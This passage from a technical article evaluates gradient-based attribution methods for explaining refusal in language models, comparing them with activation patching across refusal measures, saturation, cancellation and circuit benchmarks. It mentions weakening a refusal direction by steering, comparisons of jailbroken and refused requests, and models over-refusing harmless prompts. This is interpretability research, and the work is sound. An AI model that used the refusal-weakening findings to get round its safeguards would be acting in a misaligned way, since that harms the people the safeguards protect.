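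In another experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues weakened a refusal direction by increasing amounts, using only requests that a model initially refused both in conversation and with tools. In every model where both kinds of refusal measurably broke down, refusal with tools did so at a lower intervention strength. Refusal in conversation often persisted until the intervention was strong enough that the model began to fail at harmless tasks. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the intervention may act more specifically on one setting than on the other.

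If the result holds, the decision margin depends on the setting as well as the request. A request could be far from the switching point in a chat window and close to it once the model has tools. (The models ran with their reasoning modes off where possible, so the results may not carry over to models that deliberate before replying.)

### Choosing a refusal measure

Whether a curve looks like a step or a slope also depends on the refusal measure. In the two-option example with T = 1, these are the sizes of the slope with respect to z for four measures:

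| Measure | Complying (z = −5) | Undecided (z = 0) | Refusing (z = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of refusal, p | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| KL divergence from a certain refusal, −ln p | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Refused or not | 0 | Jumps | 0 |

The probability of refusal saturates near 0 and 1, where a large change in log-odds produces only a small change in probability. When Epifantsev and colleagues ablated attention heads that promote the answer letter in multiple-choice questions, the average probability of a refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%. This is a gain of only about 4 percentage points, but a shift of about 1.9 in log-odds. A yes-or-no measure of refusal would barely detect it, because the model would still nearly always answer with a letter.

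KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) use it to compare the first-token distributions for a refused request and a jailbroken version of it, so they don't have to choose which tokens count as refusals. The measure saturates on only one side. It has nearly its full slope when the model is complying, so it suits denoising, but it can fail completely for noising. If divergence is measured from the refusing run's own output, it starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

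Logit differences and this form of KL divergence depend only on the first token, which can mislead. Kumar and Ahuja looked at requests that a model refused in their original form but answered when jailbroken. The two replies began with the same word in 10.0% of the pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5% for Gemma-2-2B, and these cases were concentrated in a few types of jailbreak. In one example, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. In another, the "I" that opened the reply was a Roman numeral. The KL divergence is very small in such cases, so an attribution has almost nothing to explain, even though the model refused one version of the request and answered the other.

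Projecting an activation onto a refusal or harm direction avoids the first-token problem, and because the projection is linear in that activation, it doesn't saturate at the output. But it measures a signal that comes before the decision, so an attribution of the projection explains what raised that signal, which may not be what made the model refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused at different rates in the two settings even when the harm projection was the same. They used a harm direction rather than a refusal direction because most of the models complied so rarely in conversation that there were too few answered requests to compare with the refused ones.

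Measures based on the full reply can catch a refusal that starts late. Phrase matching, which takes the least compute, searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Khan and colleagues compared their phrase matcher with an independent judge on 160 replies. When the matcher flagged a refusal, it was right 97.9% of the time, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. It missed soft refusals, which contain an objection to the request but no stock phrase.

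At the two highest steering strengths, phrase matching agreed with the judge only 60% and 50% of the time, because the text had degenerated into repetition. Half the sampled replies at each strength were refusals, so a scorer that never reported a refusal would also agree 50% of the time. Phrase matching can therefore make a dose-response curve flatten or fall at high strengths only because the model has stopped writing coherent text. Nguyen and colleagues used a judge model for attacks but phrase matching for refusals of harmless XSTest questions, so they may have undercounted those refusals.

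A judge model identifies refusals more accurately than phrase matching, but people still disagree about what counts as a refusal. Joad and colleagues had three people label replies to the 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. On the full set, WildGuard matched the majority label only 89.5% of the time. One disputed reply asked for more details before recommending a restaurant, and WildGuard counted it as a refusal. Steering along the incomplete-request direction tends to produce such replies, so that curve would probably rise even more slowly under a stricter definition of refusal.

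The definition of refusal can matter more than the choice of judge. Rodríguez and colleagues don't count a reply as a refusal if the model only says that it lacks the necessary tools. By this definition, Gemma-4-12B refused 37% of harmless tasks in conversation. Counting the replies about missing tools as refusals would raise the figure to 82%.

A logit difference is still usually the best of these measures for attribution, but a judge should read the full replies to check that the first token reflects what the model went on to do.

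### Which prompts suit a linear estimate

Suppose the refusal measure is p and a component contributes c to z. The gradient estimates that removing the component lowers p by p(1 − p)c. Expanding the sigmoid one term further gives, for small c,

actual effect / estimated effect ≈ 1 + (c/2)(2p − 1)

The correction is zero at p = 0.5, where the curve is straightest. When p is close to 1, the correction is about c/2, so the estimate for a component that contributes 1 is too small by a factor of roughly 1.5. The exact factor in the three-signal example is close to this, at 1.7.

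The estimate should therefore be best for prompts that the model refuses about half the time, if the component's contribution is small. For large contributions to these prompts, the error is in the opposite direction, and the estimate is too large. For example, if z = 0 and a component contributes 6, the gradient estimate of the drop in p from removing it is 1.5, which is impossible because p starts at 0.5, and the actual drop is 0.50.

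The estimate should be least accurate for blatantly harmful requests in ordinary conversation, which models refuse almost every time. Researchers, including Son and colleagues, often choose such prompts because they make clean comparisons. Switching to a logit difference may not fix this, because blatant requests may also activate more redundant harm detectors than borderline ones do, which would cause more saturation inside the network. None of these dose-response experiments tests this possibility.

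Borderline prompts also make refusal measurements noisier. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, an estimate of that rate from 10 sampled replies has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Judges may also be less reliable on borderline replies. When Rodríguez and colleagues had a second judge regrade 40 replies from each model, agreement was lowest, at 67.5%, for Ministral-3-8B, the model that refused least often in conversation. Borderline replies can't fully explain the disagreement, since agreement was only 72.5% for Qwen3-8B, which refused 97% of the requests. A logit difference avoids both sources of noise because it is computed in a single forward pass, without sampled replies or a judge.

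## How wrong are gradient estimates, and what causes the error?

Attribution patching predicts the result of an experiment, so researchers can check it by running the experiment. Several groups have done this, but nearly all used tasks other than refusal, such as completing a sentence with the right name, recalling a fact or moving a robot arm. The agreement between prediction and experiment ranged from near-perfect to none. We can't assume the error rates are the same for refusal, but the causes of the errors are general enough to apply there too.

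The comparisons use different measures, because estimates can be wrong about the sizes of effects and still rank the components correctly. Relative error measures how far off the sizes are, and rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. A rank correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### A weak correlation that still found the circuit

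In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used both attribution patching and activation patching to score every edge in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another. A straight line fitted to the two sets of scores explained only 27% of the variation (R-squared = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

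The slope alone doesn't show this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R-squared of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, which is almost the same as the slope, so the two sets of scores must have about the same spread. Noise in the estimates is enough to produce a slope well below 1.

A second experiment gives better evidence of overestimation. Syed and colleagues took an edge with an unusually high estimate and gradually moved its activation from its original value to its value on the other prompt. The logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Attribution patching extrapolates from the steep initial slope, so it overestimates the total change. Other outlying edges behaved the same way, but the researchers chose them for their extreme estimates, so typical edges may differ.

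In the three-signal example, which started on the flat part of the curve, the gradient estimates were too low instead. A firmly refused request is more likely to start there, so underestimates are the bigger worry for refusal.

Despite the weak correlation, the top-scoring edges matched circuits worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, they matched better than the edges chosen by ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by patching them. Finding a circuit only requires the right edges to score above a cut-off, so the method can succeed even when its estimates of effect size are quite wrong. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so matching them is limited evidence.

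### Attention saturation

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching ranks too low. They found two common causes of these low rankings, attention saturation and cancellation.

An attention head computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k_t at each position t it can copy from. The dot product of the two, up to a constant factor, is a score s_t. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

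w_t = e^(s_t) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_T))

Suppose we patch only the key at position t. Then only s_t changes, and the other exponentials add up to a constant, C:

w_t = e^(s_t) / (e^(s_t) + C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_t − ln C)))

This is the sigmoid again, with s_t − ln C in place of z. The other positions divide the remaining weight in the same proportions as before.

A head at the end of the phone request might attend almost entirely to the name of the private individual, with s_t − ln C = 6 and a weight of 0.998. Patching in the key from the library request lowers s_t − ln C to −2 and the weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the starting point is w_t(1 − w_t), or about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02, about 45 times too small. The gradient also underestimates the effect of any earlier component that affects the refusal through this key, because that component's gradient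 passes through the same flat part of the softmax.

As with the two harm detectors, switching to a logit difference doesn't help. The head's value vectors, which contain the information that it copies, don't have this problem, since the head's output is linear in them as long as the weights stay fixed. Attribution patching can therefore be right about what a head copies and wrong about what makes it attend to that position. (Patching a query changes all the scores at once, so the sigmoid formula no longer applies, but the softmax can be just as flat.)

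Kramár and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, this corrected many of the misses among queries and keys. Many of the misses had involved large changes in attention weights, as expected if the explanation is right. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

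### Cancellation

A component affects the output directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through its influence on later components. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a total of +1. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is 5 − 5 = 0, which misses the component's effect entirely.

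Self-repair creates opposing effects of this kind because later components partly compensate for a change in an earlier one. Patching a refusal component that is subject to self-repair could therefore have a small effect, and the gradient estimate of that effect could be even less reliable.

To reduce the problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives an estimate of 5, so the average can't be zero. In one test, the method greatly improved the ranks of three neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which indicates heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

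Cancellation depends strongly on the prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the problem. The study compares ranks and the compute needed to find the most important components. It doesn't measure how accurate the estimated sizes are or how often attribution patching ranks a component too high.

### The error as curvature

Zhang and Wang give a more general account of the error. Let δ = a' − a be the change that a patch makes to an activation, and imagine moving from a to a' in a straight line. Attribution patching assumes that the slope of m stays the same the whole way. If the slope instead changes at a constant rate c, it is off by 0 at the start and by c at the end, which averages to ½c. The rate itself can also change, and a remainder Φ covers that:

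m(a') − m(a) = ∇m(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how much each slope changes per unit change in each entry of a. The rate at the starting point is c = δᵀHδ. The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate, so the other two terms add up to its error.

With the probability p as the refusal measure, the three-signal example splits up as follows:

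| Signal removed | Gradient estimate | Quadratic term | Remainder | Actual change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.007 | −0.003 | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| 3 | −0.020 | −0.030 | −0.063 | −0.113 |
| 6 | −0.040 | −0.118 | −0.566 | −0.724 |

Doubling a patch doubles the gradient estimate but quadruples the quadratic term, so larger patches have larger relative errors. In this example, the quadratic term accounts for most of the error only for the smallest signal. For the others, most of the error is in the remainder, although Zhang and Wang call the quadratic term dominant. They found one such case themselves on a name-completion task in Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that adding the quadratic term made the estimates worse.

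Where does the curvature come from? Take a neuron that applies an activation function f to its input z, and let F stand for everything the network computes afterwards, so that m = F(f(z)). Differentiating twice gives

m'' = F'(f(z)) · f''(z) + F''(f(z)) · f'(z)²

The first term contains the neuron's own curvature, f'', scaled by the slope of the rest of the network. The second contains the curvature of the rest of the network, F''. When researchers patch the output of an attention head or the residual stream, no activation function applies there, so f'' is zero and all of the curvature comes from downstream MLP layers, the softmaxes in later attention heads, normalisation and the conversion of logits into probabilities. Inspecting a head on its own therefore can't show whether its gradient score is reliable.

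Zhang and Wang argue that downstream curvature is also the main source of error for neurons. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, f'', and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with ½f''(z)δ² produced errors of more than 750%, worse than with no correction. But that correction omits the factor F', which differs from neuron to neuron, so it could fail even if the neuron's own curvature were the main source of error.

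Other measurements suggest that the activation function is often a source of error. Patching neurons just before the activation function gave a median error of 33 to 35%, while patching them just after it gave 4 to 6%. Only the activation function lies between the two points, so it must account for much of the difference.

### How large the errors are

The main error rates in Zhang and Wang concern the five attention heads with the largest true effects. They average the absolute errors of these five estimates and divide by the range of true effects across all heads. The results for attribution patching were:

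| Model | Completing a name | Comparing years | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The errors don't shrink with model size. They are largest for factual recall, but the patches also differed between tasks. In the name task, one name was swapped for another, while in the other two, a word near the start of the prompt was replaced with a random token. The lowest error, 7%, is somewhat doubtful because the year task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma splits these numbers.

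In Pythia-410M, the median error on factual prompts was 4% over all heads, against 69% for the top five. These figures have different denominators, so they aren't strictly comparable. But a model has hundreds of heads and most hardly matter to a given task, so an analyst who looks only at the median error could miss large errors in the heads that do matter.

One of these is head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, which helps with the name task by detecting repeated words. It has the 7th largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The 20 heads with the highest gradient scores included 95% of the true top 20 but left out L4H11.

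Zhang and Wang also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of components, which ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, attribution patching ordered about 68% of pairs correctly in the worst case and 86% in the best. The top-five error in the best case was still 52%, so attribution patching can rank components mostly correctly even when its estimates of their effect sizes are inaccurate.

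Changing the output measure made little difference. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, measured before the activation function, the error was 33% with a raw logit, 39% with a logit difference and 41% with a probability. The patches were small enough that the probability was nearly linear in the logit, which would not be true of a patch that overturns a near-certain refusal.

### Disagreement in reward models and robots

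*reward-lens* compares a linear attribution with activation patching in two reward models and finds average rank correlations between the two methods of −0.256 in the Skywork model and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For one pair of replies that differed in helpfulness, the three highest attributions in Skywork were for MLP layers 31, 30 and 29, the last three in the model. The largest patching effects were in MLP layers 0 and 1 and attention layer 0.

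This is weaker evidence against gradients than it seems, because the attribution in *reward-lens* measures only how much each layer adds directly to the final reward. A gradient would also include each layer's effects through later layers. Early layers work mostly through later ones, so they are bound to score low on the direct measure.

The patching results are also hard to interpret. Patching MLP layer 0 changed the reward by 30.3, while the average reward difference between the better and worse reply in the helpfulness set was 6.4, so the patch may have disrupted the model rather than made it treat the better reply like the worse one. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of replies, and both correlations on the safety pairs were close to zero (−0.07 and +0.08).

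*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) uses true gradient estimates on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction, patched layers in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the change in prediction error. The rank correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

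Some of the worst errors in π0.5 came from reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right". In four layers, attribution patching predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while activation patching found a strongly negative one. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect as a possible cause. Refusal is similar in that changing one word of a request can reverse what the model should do. But reversed directions don't explain the whole failure, since excluding them raised the rank correlation for π0.5 only to 0.251, which was still not significant.

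Attribution patching also underestimated most effects in π0.5, especially in early layers, where a change passes through more of the network before reaching the output. The two robot models differ in many respects, so it's unclear from the study which difference made the gradient reliable in one and useless in the other. A good result in one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

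### Evidence in favour of gradients

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact activation patching on 1,000 randomly chosen SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using ordinary text. The rank correlation was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5% of features. The paper also cites correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 from Kramár and colleagues. Agreement among the top features matters most for screening, but rank correlation doesn't show whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

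For the same features, the gradient scores agreed much less well with ablation than with patching. Their rank correlation was 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero and 0.19 with the effects of setting them to their mean. The low correlation for setting features to zero is surprising, because Sarkar and Deka multiply each feature's gradient by its activation, which is the linear estimate of that effect. The ablation tests may have been much smaller than the patching tests, since a correlation of 0.36 with the reported p-value of 0.01 would fit a sample of about 50 features. Even so, gradient scores that agree well with patching may not agree well with ablation.

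Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, except their own improved version of the method. It missed a small minority of components. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts.

Many researchers have had similar experiences. Some say informally that gradient scores, especially from integrated gradients, are almost identical to ablation scores, and that they expect errors mainly where a softmax is saturated. Much of this experience comes from simple tasks. It is compatible with the error rates above because gradients estimate most components well in most runs, so a scatter plot of all components will look convincing.

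### What separates good cases from bad ones

The type of component makes the most visible difference. These are the median errors of attribution patching that Zhang and Wang measured across several models:

| What they patched | Median error |
|---|---|
| Output of one attention head | 4–7% |
| One neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% |
| One neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% |
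| Output of a whole MLP layer | 46% |
| Whole residual stream at one layer | 42–45% |

Gradient estimates are more accurate for small components because patching one changes only a small part of what later layers receive. Replacing the whole residual stream changes all of it, so the curvature terms are large. The two rows for neurons show that estimates are more accurate when neurons are measured after a nonlinear step instead of before it, and Kramár and colleagues chose to measure them after the activation function for this reason. Queries and keys come before the attention softmax, so estimates for them are prone to error even though these components are small.

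The error also depends on the value patched in. Zhang and Wang compared patching in zeros with patching in another prompt's activations. The median error was higher for zeros in four of the five settings they tested. In GPT-2 Small on the name task, the median error was 13% for zeros and 5% for another prompt's activations. Gradient estimates of ablation effects therefore need more caution than estimates for a closely matched pair of prompts.

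For refusal, this suggests that gradient scores should be most reliable for individual heads and SAE features, compared across twin prompts such as the two phone requests. They should be least reliable for whole layers, unrelated harmful and harmless prompts, and requests the model is nearly certain to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues' study of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B partly follows this pattern, because its exact measurements covered the MLP layers.

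The shortlist of five attention heads is the weak point. Zhang and Wang found that, in the same model, the top five heads by gradient included on average 78% of the true top five on the name task, but only 46% on factual recall. If refusal is more like factual recall in this respect, the shortlist would on average miss more than half of the true top five.

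## Does integrated gradients fix saturation?

Integrated gradients captures a change in the output that a single gradient misses because of saturation, as long as it takes enough steps along the path. It then divides that change among the components, but there is more than one defensible way to divide it. A component's score can therefore be free of saturation and still poorly predict the effect of removing that component.

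### What averaging recovers

Suppose several activations a₁, a₂, … move together in a straight line from their values in the refused run to their comparison values. If α measures progress along the line, from 0 to 1, the chain rule gives the rate at which the refusal measure changes:

dm/dα = Σᵢ (∂m/∂aᵢ) · (a'ᵢ − aᵢ)

Integrating these rates over the whole path gives the total change, m(a') − m(a). Each rate is a sum of terms, one per activation, so integrating the terms separately divides the total change among the activations. Completeness therefore holds however curved m is.

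In the three-signal example, z falls from 5 to −5 along the path. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.0066 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Its average over the path is 0.0987, about 15 times the slope at the start. Multiplying this average by 6 gives the largest signal's score of 0.592. Any continuous path from a firm refusal to firm compliance crosses the steep part of the sigmoid, so the exact integral always includes it.

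Completeness rules out a false zero only when a single activation changes. When several change together, a component that raises m in the first half of the path and lowers it in the second can still score zero.

### How many steps are enough

In practice, researchers average the gradient over a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points are enough for the three-signal example, where they give a total of 0.980 instead of 0.987.

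But if the signals and the bias were ten times as large, z would fall from 50 to −50. The five points would be at 30, 10, −10, −30 and −50, where the sigmoid is almost flat, and the total would be 0.002 instead of 1. With ten points, one would be exactly at z = 0, and the total would be 2.5. A logit difference of 50 is unrealistic, but an attention head could switch from one token to another within a similarly small fraction of the path.

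Completeness offers a check for this error, because the scores should add up to m(a') − m(a), which takes only two forward passes to measure. Sundararajan and colleagues report that their method usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calls, whereas studies of language models often use 5 or 10. If the scores pass the check, their total is right, but the way it is divided among them can still be misleading.

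### One total, many ways to divide it

In the earlier example of two harm detectors, r = min(1, a + b) and the total change is 10. If a rises from 0 to 1 before b rises, a gets all 10 and b gets nothing. If b rises first, b gets all 10, and if both rise together, each gets 5. All three divisions satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. They prove that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But components of a trained model rarely have interchangeable roles. Suppose the first detector is three times as strong:

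r = min(1, 3a + b)

On the straight path, r reaches its cap a quarter of the way along, by which point a has an attribution of 7.5 and b has 2.5. Yet either detector alone is enough for a refusal, so removing either changes nothing. The first detector scores higher only because it raises r faster before the cap.

Another option is to switch the components on one at a time and average each one's effect over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, and it gives both detectors 5 even in the unequal case. With n components there are n! orders, so practical versions approximate the average. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that some of the combinations this produces may be very different from anything in the training data.

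The straight line has a similar problem, because it passes through vectors that don't correspond to any words. An example is the point halfway between the token vectors for a private individual's name and those for "the city library". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that such a blend is possible only in embedding space, where tokens are vectors, not in text. The model may behave oddly at these points, but their gradients count as much as those from real prompts.

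The choice of baseline matters at least as much for refusal. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest setting the token vectors to zero, while Hanna and colleagues use a paired prompt. If the baseline for the phone request is the paired library prompt, every token the two prompts share, including "phone number", has a' − a = 0 and scores exactly zero. With zero vectors as the baseline, "phone number" can get credit, but so can "How" and the chat template's markers.

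The choice of baseline also changes the total of the scores. If m is 5 for the refused request, −5 for its harmless twin and 2 for a prompt of zero vectors, the scores add up to 10 with the twin as the baseline and 3 with the zero vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is near zero. For a logit difference, that would mean a baseline on which the model is undecided, and there is no particular reason to expect zero vectors to have this effect. The twin is not neutral either, but it at least represents a request that the model would answer. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report their baseline and path with the scores, because the scores have no meaning without them.

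### From inputs to circuits

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching applied to the connections between components. Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG, which scores the edge from component u to component v as

(z'ᵤ − zᵤ) · average of ∇ᵥm over S blended prompts

where zᵤ and z'ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two prompts and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of m with respect to the input of v. They use S = 5. The same blended prompts serve every edge, so EAP-IG needs only about five times as many gradients as EAP, however many edges there are.

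This saving breaks completeness, because internal activations don't change evenly when the prompts are blended evenly. Suppose a component computes h = x², the rest of the network computes m = h², and x goes from 0 to 1. All of the change in m, which is 1, passes through h. But the gradient with respect to h is 2h, which averages ⅔ along the path, so h gets a score of ⅔ instead of 1.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits that EAP and EAP-IG found in GPT-2 Small on six tasks. Plain EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement. Many attention heads in its circuits had no incoming edges, and pruning them left nothing of the circuits with 100 or 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. When the model had to name the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher in faithfulness than plain EAP's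 at every size. On the name-completion task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on activation patching soon passed 0.8.

Unlike plain attribution patching, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence from the original output, because the gradient at the blended prompts isn't zero.

A method can find better circuits without scoring edges more accurately. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's when measured against activation patching, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with patching. But its scores had a higher linear correlation with patching effects (above 0.8 on every task), and its top 50 or so edges included more of the right ones. Averaging therefore seems to help mainly with the few edges that matter most, which also determine whether a small circuit works.

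In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for one edge on the name task was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method, EAP-GP, bends the path to avoid such regions. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the comparison activation.

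These are the results on the name task in GPT-2 Small, for circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges:

| Method | Faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 62.4% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | 80.1% | 233 seconds |

Flat regions don't bias an exact integral, though, because components should get hardly any credit where m hardly changes. They only waste steps, which matters when there are just five. EAP-IG could have used more than 20 steps in the time that EAP-GP took, which would have been a fairer comparison.

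EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the activations rather than by the steps along its path, and its update rule doesn't force the path to end at the comparison activation. Its scores therefore aren't guaranteed to satisfy completeness. The method is better thought of as a heuristic for choosing where to measure gradients.

The advantage was smaller in larger models. On the name task in GPT-2 XL, circuits with 2.4% of the edges had a faithfulness of 82.3% with EAP, 81.3% with EAP-IG and 83.0% with EAP-GP. EAP-GP had a much larger advantage on the task of naming a word's category, where its smallest circuits in GPT-2 XL had a faithfulness of 74.7%, compared with 60.5% for EAP-IG.

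### How well the scores predict experiments

Zhang and Wang measured how much integrated gradients improves on attribution patching for single attention heads. The errors are again those for the five heads with the largest true effects:

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% |
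| | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Recalling a fact | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Integrated gradients removes most of the error on the name task in three of the four models, but much less of it on the other tasks. This is surprising because Zhang and Wang gave each head its own path, which makes the exact integral equal to the effect of patching the head. Any remaining error should come from using only ten steps.

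However, more steps don't seem to help. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.8% with the compute of about 40 steps. Another correction in the same study, which uses the curvature of m and should also converge on the patching effect, had almost the same error as integrated gradients for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B (40.7% against 40.6%). This may be because the estimates and the patching experiments differ in some detail, such as numerical precision or the token positions they cover. If so, the table understates how accurate integrated gradients can be.

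Researchers usually don't have enough compute to use a separate path for each component. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs less compute, moving all the components along one path. They gave models stories about ethical dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. Then they trained a small module to edit the activations at one layer so that the model would behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They used integrated gradients to score the edit at each token, scaling all the edits up together in 16 steps.

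To check the scores, Im and colleagues removed edits one at a time. In each response they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients added some information, though less than the first two correlations suggest. Including the five largest scores probably also raised the correlations, because big differences are easier to rank. The experiment did not involve refusal, but it tested whether an edit's share of a joint change predicts the effect of removing that edit alone, which a refusal study would also need to know.

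### A benchmark on which 1 is a perfect match and the leader has 5.6

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares attribution methods by the circuits they produce. It covers 12 combinations of models and tasks, including the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Its main score is roughly the average faithfulness over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model.

The leading method in 2026 came from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Matryoshka attribution learns its attribution scores by training. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, keeps the components with the highest current scores, and replaces the others, fully or partly, with their activations from a paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer. Arora and colleagues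 prove that after one training step the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, shifted by a constant. Further training lets each score adapt to which other components remain in the circuit. They also applied the method to refusal.

In their own tests, the trained scores significantly outperformed both integrated gradients and activation patching of one component at a time. Activation patching has no approximation error, so its lower score means that the benchmark measures something other than accuracy about single components. The benchmark rewards choosing sets of components that work well together.

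A method whose circuits reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 doesn't show faithfulness in the ordinary sense either. A method scores higher only if its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against it. A refusal circuit with a faithfulness of 5 would favour refusal far more strongly than the model it was supposed to explain.

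Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score can go far above 1 and depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ordering of components scores about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. They therefore added a second measure, which gives more weight to small circuits and checks only whether the right answer still ranks above the alternative.

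### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

Integrated gradients can also score the words of a prompt. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, used it to look for the words that make models refuse harmless requests such as "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" Each prompt in their dataset comes with annotations of the words likely to cause a refusal. They compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B by how often the highlighted words matched the annotations:

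| Method | How it scores a word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Estimates its Shapley value | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient from a baseline to the prompt | 0.76 |
| Feature ablation | Masks or removes the word and measures the change in output | 0.71 |

These figures measure how well each method agrees with the annotators, who may be wrong about the model. If Llama refused a request because of a word the annotators didn't expect, a method that found this word would score lower. Feature ablation comes last even though it is the only one of the three that directly measures what happens without each word. It might have missed triggers in prompts with two alarming words, either of which was enough for a refusal, or it might have been right where the annotators were wrong.

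Yuan and colleagues then told the model to ignore the words that SHAP had flagged. The share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. This is weak evidence that the words were causing the refusals, because the increase is small and they didn't test the effect of ignoring randomly chosen words. They also didn't repeat the test with the words from the other two methods, so it doesn't show which method is best.

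### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients is no better than guessing for answering some questions about a model. These questions are about what happens when one feature changes by up to some amount δ from its current value, such as whether the output goes up or down.

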